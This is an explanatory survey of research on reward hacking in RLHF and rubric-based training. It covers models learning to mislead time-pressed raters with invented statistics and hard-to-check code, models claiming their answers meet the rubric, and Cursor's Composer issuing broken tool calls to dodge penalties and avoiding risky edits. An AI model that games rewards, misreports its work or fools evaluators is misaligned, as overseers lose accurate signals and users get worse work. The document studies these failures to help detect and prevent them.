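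Wen and colleagues also report that raters approved wrong answers with more confidence after training. The way they paid raters weakens this finding. When raters judged programs, a correct verdict earned \$9 at full confidence and \$4 at 75% confidence, while a wrong one earned \$1 at full confidence and \$2 at 75%. A rater who cared only about money would claim full confidence whenever they had better than a one-in-six chance of being right. The researchers warn against reading the confidence levels as probabilities.

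To check that the flawed rewards were responsible, the researchers also trained models directly on correctness and had raters judge a subset of 160 questions. Correctness rose, false positives increased much less than under the flawed rewards, and approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, this training did not improve the explanations, and raters often chose "unsure". A developer who compared models by rater approval could therefore prefer one trained on a flawed reward to one that was right more often.

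### How the wrong answers became convincing

Before reinforcement learning, the reading model often gave poor arguments for its wrong answers. An argument might begin by defending option A and end by defending option B, or include an invented quotation unrelated to the question. After training, its arguments defended one option throughout and used evidence that looked relevant. On a question about what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals, the trained model chose the wrong option and supported it with statistics that Wen and colleagues classify as invented, including gains of \$1.7 billion a year for the British economy and \$16 billion for the American. The rater agreed, citing the statistics. In other cases, the model quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, which can mislead even a rater who looks up the quotation.

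After training, the programs were harder to check. Wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first test a rater wrote, whereas those from the trained model could pass all three to five. They also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, and were less likely to contain the obvious mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

In one problem, the program must determine whether parts of a list of 1s and −1s can be rearranged to add up to zero. The starting model put its faulty logic in a short function called "check", where raters could easily find the error. The trained model wrote nested loops with no functions. Its program passed 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's, but it passed every test the rater wrote.

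The programming reward depended only on two easy tests, so training reinforced whatever passed easy tests. Raters in a hurry also write easy tests, so the same programs passed their tests too. The effect carried over surprisingly well from an automatic reward to people who had played no part in the training.

### Could the models have learned the right answers?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll question whether the training was realistic. They found that a trained reading model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, either A or B depending on the model. The starting model already chose B 88.5% of the time.

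Chandna and colleagues found two causes in the code. First, the code cut each passage at 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, so the policy received only the start of it during training. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to answer the question. GPT-4o judged 88.6% of the shortened training passages and 86.4% of the shortened validation passages insufficient. GPT-4o can make mistakes, but it answered at least 92% of the questions correctly from the full text. Second, both reward models scored the argument using only the question and the options, without the passage, so they could not check quotations.

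A policy in this position can seldom work out the right answer, and its scorer can't recognise one. With the general reward, accuracy on two-option questions went from about 52% to about 50%. The model was close to guessing both before and after training, so it had almost no accuracy to lose as it became more persuasive. It may have been able to do better, though, since accuracy rose when Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly.

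The critics then repeated the training with the general reward. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama-3.1-8B, which handles longer texts, and changed the prompts so the model reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. When they restored the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. Access to the full passage therefore explains most of the improvement.

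Chandna and colleagues' results don't support their further claim that the original reward hacking was entirely due to the missing text. They define reward hacking as reward rising while correctness falls, and this had already disappeared in the run with shortened passages. The small fall in correctness in the original may therefore have depended on the older model or the prompts. Their definition is also narrower than the original claim, which was that approval rose *without* a matching rise in correctness. A policy whose accuracy stays near chance while its reward rises would still fit that claim.

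Their retrained model still got 28% of the questions wrong. They did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether raters would find those wrong answers more convincing than before. They also tested only one of the three conditions, because each run needed eight high-end graphics processors for about three days.

In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers say the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They still call the deception unintended because they hadn't prompted the models to deceive or explicitly rewarded it. They say shortened inputs are common in widely used training software, even if the largest laboratories can avoid them. They left the passage out of the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source, as in earlier experiments where judges didn't see the whole text.

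Chandna and colleagues reply that the judges in those experiments had other help, including debates and a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine. They also object that the paper never mentions the shortened passages. A commenter on a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, adds that the paper presented its set-up as ordinary practice and that researchers citing it had taken it that way.

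The critics are right about the reading results. The rise in false positives from 46.7% to 70.2% was measured in real people, but training in that setting could reward little except persuasion, so the rise should not be used to estimate how much ordinary RLHF misleads raters. It is more relevant to the parts of a long task where nobody can check the answer, such as a forecast of next year's battery sales. For last year's sales figures, which the agent can look up, the rerun is probably a better guide.

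The programming result holds up better. The code also shortened about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code and so caused part of the loss of readability. But most problems were complete, and the scorer ran the programs instead of judging how they sounded. The critics say they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect. The main limitation is that the reward was a stand-in for human verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show what training on those verdicts would have produced. It does show what happens when a scorer runs only two easy tests, and that people with ten minutes can be misled by the same programs.

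### Giving raters more time or more help

The experiment showed that raters short of time were misled, but it didn't vary the time limits, so it doesn't show how much of the error was due to the shortage or whether more time would help. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the starting model's (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but still made more mistakes. The study also didn't compare raters of different skill.

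The benefit of longer deliberation can also be lost when a reward model is trained on the judgments. False positives rose by 24.1 points under the task-specific reward, whose judges had no time limit, and by 23.5 points under the general reward. The judges for the task-specific reward came from an earlier study in which they could use verified quotations, but the reward model received the arguments without the verification. It could therefore learn which arguments careful judges had accepted, but not the checks behind their decisions.

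The earlier example of the market reports shows how much help may be needed. Wrong approvals added 0.08 to policy A's success rate of 0.60, and 0.30 to policy B's 0.50. Suppose that some form of help removes a share $q$ of the wrong approvals for both policies. The worse policy B still wins if

$$0.50 + 0.30(1-q) > 0.60 + 0.08(1-q)$$

which is true whenever $q$ is below about 55%. Help that halves the number of wrong approvals would still leave B ahead, with a score of 0.65 compared with 0.64. If the help came from fully reviewing randomly chosen reports, the company would have to review more than half of them.

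The company can do far fewer full reviews if it gives each one more weight. Suppose it fully reviews a random 10% of reports and, when a review contradicts the quick rating, adds ten times the correction to the score. A wrong report that the quick rater accepted then scores 1 without a full review and 1 − 10 = −9 with one, which averages to 0, the correct score. The average is correct whatever policy the agent follows, so the agent gains nothing on average by fooling the quick rater. However, the scores are much noisier, which slows learning. The method also fails if the agent can predict which reports will get a full review, or if the reviewers are wrong or can't yet know the answer, as with a forecast for next year.

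AI systems could provide some of the extra scrutiny. Wen and colleagues list several approaches, including breaking the task into smaller parts, generating test cases, critiquing the work and having models debate opposing answers. Their own raters heard only one side, but an opposing model with access to the whole passage could have pointed out an invented quotation if training had rewarded it for doing so.

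Research on debate has had mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues reported that two-turn debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Khan and colleagues in 2024 reported favourable results for debate, using QuALITY passages that the judges could not read in full. Wen and colleagues note that most research on assistance doesn't test it on subtle, misleading errors. A critic that catches ordinary mistakes may miss the ones that remain after training has removed those a rater would notice.

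Their test of an automatic detector, which examines a model's internal activity for signs of bad output, illustrates the problem. The detector scored 99.3%, where guessing gives 50%, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. But even an improved version did little better than guessing on the RLHF models. This may be because training only made high-scoring answers more common, so these models never had to distinguish internally between honest and misleading work.

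Access to evidence is probably the most promising kind of help so far, although the best result comes from an automatic scorer. The reward model in Chandna and colleagues' rerun was given the passage, along with instructions to distrust any quotation that a checker had not matched to the text. Li and colleagues' monitoring method also depended on checking quotations.

A quotation check is quick and needs no judgment, but it only establishes that the words appear in the source. It would have caught the quotations the reading model invented but passed the real fragments it quoted misleadingly, so further training could shift the model from inventing quotations to misusing real ones. In the battery report, the same check would confirm that a sales figure appears in the cited document, even if the agent had put it under the wrong year.

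## Expert grading of professional work and the rubrics that stand in for it

A rater who writes market reports for a living and has more than half an hour to check one might well notice a sales figure under the wrong year. OpenAI arranged roughly this kind of grading for GDPval, a test of how well AI models do professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the deliverable an expert produced in response, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. The researchers report an average of seven hours of expert work per task, but their summary table gives a mean of 8.6 hours and a median of 4, so a minority of very long tasks accounts for much of the average.

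### How the experts compared deliverables

Experts graded 220 of the tasks by blind comparison. A grader from the relevant occupation saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained the ranking. Each model's main score was how often graders judged its deliverable at least as good as the human expert's. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders assessed each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The blinding wasn't perfect, because models have recognisable styles and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

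Graders spent more than an hour on the average comparison, and an average of 109 minutes the first time they judged a given task. An expert would need an estimated 404 minutes to do the task. The graders spent far longer examining the work than the three or ten minutes in Wen and colleagues' study, but they still judged it before anyone had used it.

GDPval is a measurement in which Patwardhan and colleagues used the experts' choices to calculate win rates and to train an automatic grader. They suggest that training or better tooling could make agents more thorough on such tasks, but they don't present this as an account of how OpenAI trains its models.

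Choices like these could still serve as a reward, so it matters what influenced them. Besides correctness, graders often considered structure, style, format, appearance and relevance. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models, with 47.6% of its deliverables rated as good as or better than the expert's, and it did especially well on document formatting and slide layout. GPT-5 stood out for accuracy and lost mainly because of formatting errors. Its win rate rose by five points when the researchers gave it a long prompt about checking its files, mostly for layout but also for correctness, so layout may not explain the whole gain. Clients have good reason to want readable slides, but an agent trained on these choices could also earn more reward by polishing a report whose forecast is wrong.

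Win rates also don't show how bad a failure is. The researchers asked other experts to review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. Most often, these experts judged its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated the work bad or catastrophic in about 29% of the ratings, including about 3% where they rated it catastrophic. A reward based only on which deliverable won would treat all these failures alike. In another 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's deliverable was better.

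### What 71% agreement means

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues turned each judgment into a score: 1 if the grader preferred the model's deliverable, 0 if they preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two scores $H_1$ and $H_2$ for the same deliverable is

$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

On average, two experts agreed 70.8% of the time by this measure, and an expert and the automatic grader agreed 65.7% of the time.

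Some of this agreement is due to chance. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons. Ignoring ties, two graders who each picked its work at random at that rate would agree in 78% of cases. For GPT-5, which won 39%, the same calculation gives 52%. Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work is easier to tell apart from an expert's.

A rough calculation turns agreement into accuracy. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, and that each expert finds it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

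$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.708$$

which gives $p \approx 0.82$. On the same assumptions, the automatic grader is right about 74% of the time.

Agreement figures can't show whether these errors are random or systematic, because experts who are all misled by the same confident forecast will still agree. The automatic grader, which is based on GPT-5, matched the experts' scores less well on work by capable OpenAI models. The researchers connect this with earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. Agents could learn to exploit such a bias during training.

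### From expert judgment to a rubric score

One of the training runs described below scored about a million answers. If grading each answer took an hour, one expert would need nearly 500 years of full-time work. A *rubric* lets a smaller amount of expert judgment cover more answers. An expert writes a list of weighted criteria for a task, and a language model, the *judge*, decides whether each answer meets each criterion. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a test of medical answers. Large training sets often use criteria generated by a language model, which makes the expert's role even less direct.

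Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the verdicts into a reward like this:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge decides the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. Negative weights mark faults, so an answer earns those points by avoiding the fault. The table applies the formula and an invented rubric to the battery report that has the 2022 figure in its 2024 column.

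| Criterion | Weight | Holds? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a 2024 sales figure for each of the five largest markets | 5 | yes | 5 |
| Names a source for every sales figure | 3 | yes | 3 |
| Forecasts three years of sales and explains the method | 6 | yes | 6 |
| Explains at least three risks to the forecast | 2 | no, only two | 0 |
| Opens with a one-page summary | 1 | yes | 1 |
| Contains a sales figure that doesn't match its source | −8 | yes | 0 |
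| **Total** | **25** | | **15** |

The report scores 15/25 = 0.60. A careless judge might count two risks as three and miss the wrong figure, which would raise the score to 1.00. Some researchers subtract penalties and divide by the positive weights alone, which gives (15 − 8)/17 = 0.41. The choice of formula makes no difference under GRPO because, for any one rubric, the second score is a multiple of the first plus a constant, and standardising scores within a group removes both the scale factor and the constant.

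The rubric gives the most weight to accurate figures, but the agent may gain more by explaining another risk. Explaining a third risk adds 2/25 = 0.08 to the score. Correcting the wrong figure adds 8/25 = 0.32, but only when the judge would have noticed the error. If the judge notices one time in five, the correction adds 0.064 on average. Training would then reinforce an extra paragraph on risks more strongly than a careful check of the spreadsheet.

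### Comparing the training judge with a stronger one

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions. In each field, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, also graded answers throughout training, but its grades did not affect the reward.

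Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members said the answer didn't meet. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On the medical questions, models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters showed much the same rise under the weak judge.

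The wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, the judge gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as naming two risks instead of three. In the second, it credited a claim that the answer only implied. In the third, it accepted something on the right topic in place of the specific point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but the split among the three groups was nearly the same.

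Testing the judges beforehand would have given little warning. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 out of 100 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 on a standard measure of accuracy against medical experts' verdicts. The test used different rubrics and answers from those in training, so the comparison is loose. But it fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that a checker's initial error rate doesn't predict the damage it does. The panel members scored about 80 as well, so their verdicts also only approximate what experts would say.

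Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), several of whom also work at Scale AI, found a similar gap on test questions from outside the training set. In *Rubric Dropout*, they used the same weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, to train a newer model, Qwen3-8B. Every 20 steps, they had the model's answers graded by both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much. On medical questions, both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap widened from 29 points to as much as 44. On scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. Greater strictness would lower the stronger judge's scores throughout, so it can't explain why they fell while the training judge's scores rose. But the stronger judge's errors might also have changed as the answers did.

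### Credit for claiming to meet the rubric

Some answers earned credit without providing the required content. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) at Meta and New York University first trained a model to imitate answers that a larger model had written with the rubric in view. They then applied reinforcement learning with rubric scores. The trained model never saw the rubric, but it increasingly wrote that its answers were correct, complete or in line with a rubric. By step 600, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of its answers to scientific questions.

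In one flagged answer, to a physics problem, the model claimed that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it full marks but gave 0.648 to another model's answer, which set out formulas for the required quantities. When the researchers told the same judge to ignore such claims and regrade the flagged answers, the first model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

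In its first stage, the second model instead wrote its own answers and learned to match, word by word, the predictions of a larger model that could see the rubric. After reinforcement learning, the search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and regrading lowered its score from 0.894 to 0.889. A search for set phrases can miss claims worded differently, but the small drop on regrading also suggests that the model made little use of such claims. Imitating answers written to satisfy a rubric may have taught the first model the habit that the judge then rewarded.

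All of these experiments used small models that wrote single answers. In a task that takes an agent hours, the judge has much more to check, and the agent has more chances to describe its own work favourably.

### High marks for worse answers

A stronger judge can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the stronger judge with its untrained version. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

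The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward adding content. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and under 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Training raised the share of the first kind of criterion that the model satisfied from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Without the one negative criterion in the battery rubric, for example, the sample report would score 15/17 = 0.88 with the wrong figure still in it.

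The judges' instructions may account for part of the preference for the untrained model. When the judges worked without the rubric, they were prompted to count false claims and to rank a short, accurate answer above a long list with several errors. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it favours shorter answers. On questions from HealthBench, the trained model's overall rating was only 0.24 points lower than the untrained model's. The researchers also didn't retrain the model with a more balanced rubric, so the link to the weights is a correlation.

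### Dropping criteria at random

If the rubric is fixed, a trick that satisfies one criterion can earn credit at every training step. Yang and colleagues therefore remove a random share $f$ of the criteria at each step and score answers on the rest. They score all attempts at the same question with the same reduced rubric, which keeps the scores comparable.

To see what this does, write $\delta_k$ for the judge's verdict on an attempt under criterion $k$ minus the group's average verdict. The attempt's lead over its group is then $u = \sum_k w_k\delta_k$. If each criterion stays with probability $1-f$, independently of the others, the lead after dropout has

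$$\text{mean } (1-f)\,u \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{variance } f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

If an attempt leads by 4 points and $f$ is one half, the average lead after dropout is 2, however the points are spread across criteria. If all 4 points come from one criterion, the lead is 4 half the time and 0 the other half, with a standard deviation of 2. If they come equally from eight criteria, the standard deviation is only 0.71. Dropout therefore makes the training signal less reliable for an answer that relies on a single trick than for one that is better in many ways. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

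The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, in percentages.

| | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout, best score in the run | 31.2 | 67.5 |
| No dropout, average over steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30% of criteria dropped, same steps | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| About 50% of criteria dropped, same steps | 30.1 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline without preventing it. On scientific questions, the stronger judge's score still fell by 16 to 18 points from its peak. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have improved on its later average by about 17 points, while dropout improved on it by 7. Dropping about 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than dropping none. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, dropping half of the criteria brought no gain on medical questions. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may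 be noise.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same habit and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together raises this to 50%. In the experiments, grouping further improved the stronger judge's scores in both fields and at every model size.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to tell, without a stronger judge, when quality has peaked and training should stop. They show the model the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. In all four runs, it reached its low point within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it. Because the measure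 relies on the rubric, it can't detect faults that the rubric leaves out.

### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RubricArmor, that looks for and fixes gaps in the rubric before training begins, whereas dropout leaves the rubric unchanged. One language model writes an answer designed to pass every criterion while failing the task. If the answer earns full marks and a separate quality judge confirms that it has a serious defect, another model revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks. A reviewer then checks that the revision catches the defect and keeps the other valid criteria. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change.

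In their example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric also checks the city's location. For the battery report, the attacker might write a report that has every required section but lists old sales figures under the wrong year. The negative criterion in the sample rubric would repair this.

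RubricArmor tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which the better answer was known. Repaired rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics taken directly from a language model. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible weaknesses instead of writing actual bad answers. The gain didn't come from making the rubrics much longer, since the average number of criteria on one benchmark rose only from 4.36 to 4.66.

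They then trained three small models with rubrics from the different methods. RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. Its advantage held after they adjusted for length and style, which they describe as indirect evidence that it reduces reward hacking. A more direct test would compare the training judge's scores with a stronger judge's during training. Any defect that the quality judge can't recognise stays in the rubric. The attacks also come before training, so the policy may later find a gap that the attacker never tried.

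### Why effort moves towards what is graded

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a similar problem, in which workers divide their effort among several tasks, some of which are hard for the employer to measure. They showed that workers shift effort towards the tasks that are easy to measure. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for instance, has reason to spend less time on anything the test leaves out.

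Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this *multitask principal-agent model* to AI. The agent has a limited budget of effort and puts an amount $e_i$ into each quality $i$ of its work, which produces quality $g_i(e_i)$ with diminishing returns. The designer values quality $i$ at $v_i$, and the evaluation gives it weight $r_i$. A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the designer's own goals. The agent then acts as if it were maximising $\sum_i a_i\, g_i(e_i)$, where

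$$a_i = \begin{cases}\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)v_i & \text{if the evaluation covers quality } i\\ (1-\lambda)v_i & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

The ungraded qualities have the lowest weights relative to their true value. Wang and Huang prove that the agent therefore puts less effort into them than the designer would choose.

Suppose the agent has four hours to divide between presentation, which the rater grades, and accuracy, which the rater can't check. The designer values them equally, so both $v_i$ are 1, the grade gives presentation a weight of 1, and each quality equals the square root of the hours spent on it. The work is most valuable to the designer when the agent spends two hours on each. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the agent spends 3.2 hours on presentation and 0.8 on accuracy, and the work loses 5% of its value. With $\lambda = 0.9$, accuracy gets less than three minutes, and the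 loss is 23%. In this model, a modest bias in grading causes a small loss, but the loss rises steeply as the grade has more influence on the agent.

Two of Wang and Huang's further claims are weaker. They say that a graded quality gets too little effort whenever the evaluation gives it less weight than the designer does, but the example contradicts this. If the grade's weight on presentation drops to 0.9 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, presentation still gets 3.1 hours instead of the ideal two, because the weight on accuracy is even further below its true value. They also argue that a single overall score can't solve the problem, because it gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. But maximising a single score would give the ideal division of effort if that score always rose and fell with the total value of the work. GRPO reduces every rubric to one number anyway, so what matters is whether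 a change in each quality changes that number.

### Does the model fit trained agents?

Wang and Huang leave experiments to future work. The rubric studies support the direction they predict, since completeness rose with training while correctness and conciseness fell. It is less clear how well their assumptions apply here.

A fixed budget of effort poorly describes a language model whose answers nearly tripled in length, because it could add content without cutting anything else. Correctness may have fallen simply because each extra claim is another chance to be wrong. The theory leaves this out by making each quality depend only on its own share of effort. The budget assumption better suits an agent with a time limit, since time spent on charts leaves less for checking figures. Qualities can also support each other, as when careful reasoning improves both a graded summary and an ungraded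 forecast. Wang and Huang accept that this would reduce the distortion.

The model also assumes that the agent has already found the best division of effort, whereas training moves towards it only gradually. In the early part of the rubric runs, the stronger judge's score rose along with the training judge's, presumably because the policy was still learning skills that both rewarded. The model has no such learning phase, so it describes the later decline better than the early improvement. It also does not account for false claims of meeting the rubric, which involve no effort on any quality and earn credit only because the judge makes a mistake.

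$\lambda$ is also hard to measure. Wang and Huang suggest comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. This makes sense for a worker who relaxes when the manager leaves, but a policy that learned to pad its reports during training may pad them just as much when nobody is grading. The comparison would then put $\lambda$ near zero, even though the grades had shaped the behaviour.

The framework makes a further prediction about agents that use tools. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. With $T$ tools, of which a fraction $\alpha$ of pairs interact, the number of qualities is at least

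$$T + \alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

If one pair of tools in five interacts, this gives 19 qualities for 10 tools and 196 for 40. An evaluation that covers one quality per tool would cover 53% of the qualities for 10 tools and 20% for 40. Wang and Huang prove that coverage approaches zero as the number of tools grows, unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of that number. The proof counts every quality equally, so low coverage may do limited harm if most interactions matter little.

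They also conjecture that sufficiently capable agents would put effort into making their work harder to evaluate. They don't have a full proof, and the argument assumes an agent that weighs the benefits of doing so. Work can also become harder to evaluate without such an agent, as with the hard-to-read programs in Wen and colleagues' study.

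## A coding agent trained on its users' reactions

Unlike the graders in the studies so far, a programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug has a use for the work, and often finds out within minutes whether the program runs. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, records what programmers do next and uses it to train its own agent, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the method in March 2026 in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The method is still unusual. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes most use of user feedback in coding agents as passive and offline, meaning that developers extract it from old logs for a later round of training.

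Most of Composer's training takes place in simulation. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model attempts each problem several times in a copy of a real coding session and is rewarded for code that is correct, concise and well engineered. Extra rewards and penalties cover coding style, communication and bad habits such as leaving to-do items unfinished. Jackson and colleagues say they train on live use because, although a codebase is fairly easy to copy, the person directing the work is not, and a model that imitates users would add errors of its own.

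### From a user's reaction to a new version

Each cycle of live training has four steps:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer, and Cursor's software turns these responses into rewards. One cycle draws on billions of tokens.
2. The training algorithm adjusts all the model's weights according to those rewards.
3. Cursor runs the new version on its test suites to look for significant regressions.
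4. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to users, and their responses feed the next cycle.

The whole process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

Jackson and colleagues don't give the reward formula or a full list of the reactions behind it, but they say part of the reward comes from the edits Composer makes. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two measures that Cursor uses to compare versions of the software around its models. The "Keep Rate" is the share of the agent's code changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. For the other measure, a language model reads users' replies and judges whether they were satisfied. Heule and Katz don't say whether Cursor also uses either measure as a training reward.

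Cursor has published a simplified reward rule for an earlier system, Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit as they type. In the example that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user will accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

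$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so a suggestion is worth showing only if $p$ is above 25%. The model that came out of this training made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes over the same amount of use, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. Nearly all of the improvement lay in showing fewer unwanted suggestions.

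The same account explains why Cursor releases new versions so often. The training algorithm estimates which way to move the model's weights $\theta$ from the formula

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)\; R(s,a)\right]$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and the gradient of $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ is the change in weights that makes that action more likely. The average is correct only if the actions come from the policy $\pi$ that is being updated, so after each update Cursor needs fresh reactions to the new version. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, the signal is noisy and training needs large batches. One likely reason is that a real user usually sees only one response to each request, so there are no other attempts to compare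 it with.

The test suites in step 3 include CursorBench, which Naman Jain (2026) describes in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*. Cursor takes most of the tasks from its own engineers' work, tracing finished code back to the request that produced it. The median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public tests. Jain acknowledges that such suites miss cases where the output looks right to a grader but works less well for a developer, so Cursor also compares versions on live users.

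### What the live comparison measured

Jackson and colleagues report one such comparison, an A/B test in which some users get a new version and others the old one. For Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, reported without the number of users, the length of the test or margins of error, and it isn't clear whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. The test didn't measure whether the code was correct, secure or easy to maintain.

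A persistence rate can also rise because the agent attempts less. Suppose 70 of 100 requests are routine and 30 are risky, and users keep 90% of the routine edits and 50% of the risky ones. If the agent makes all 100 edits, users keep 78 of them. If it avoids 20 of the risky edits, users keep 68 of 80. The persistence rate rises from 78% to 85%, but the agent does less useful work. Nothing suggests that this explains the Composer 1.5 result, but ruling it out would require knowing what share of requests led to an edit in each version. At one point in its training, Composer did begin to avoid risky edits.

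### Broken tool calls

Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so an attempt containing one could never receive a negative reward. Composer began to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

To see why this helped the agent's score, suppose that success gives a reward of 1 and failure −1. An agent with a probability $q$ of success then averages $2q-1$ on a real attempt, or −0.6 if $q$ is 20%. A discarded attempt adds nothing to the update, which has the same effect as a reward of 0 in the formula above. Breaking the call is therefore better for the agent's score whenever $q$ is below one half. No update rewards the broken call directly, but training makes real attempts at hard tasks less likely, and the alternatives become more likely because the probabilities of all actions add up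 to 1. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer broke the calls deliberately, but the scoring rule would favour the habit even without that intention.

Discarding these examples also makes the agent's success rate look higher in the training data than it really is. If 60 of 100 attempts succeed and half of the 40 failures contain a broken call, the recorded success rate is 60 out of 80, or 75%, instead of 60%.

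Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they noticed the problem. Heule and Katz describe alerts at Cursor that could reveal a similar one by comparing each tool's error rate with its normal level for each model. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. If a broken call is penalized as much as a failure, a real attempt scores higher on average whenever it has any chance of success.

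### Questions in place of edits

Composer began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because a response that only asks a question contains no code and can't be penalized for bad code. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but the incentive to ask never reversed because of what Jackson and colleagues call a quirk in the reward function. Without intervention, the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply.

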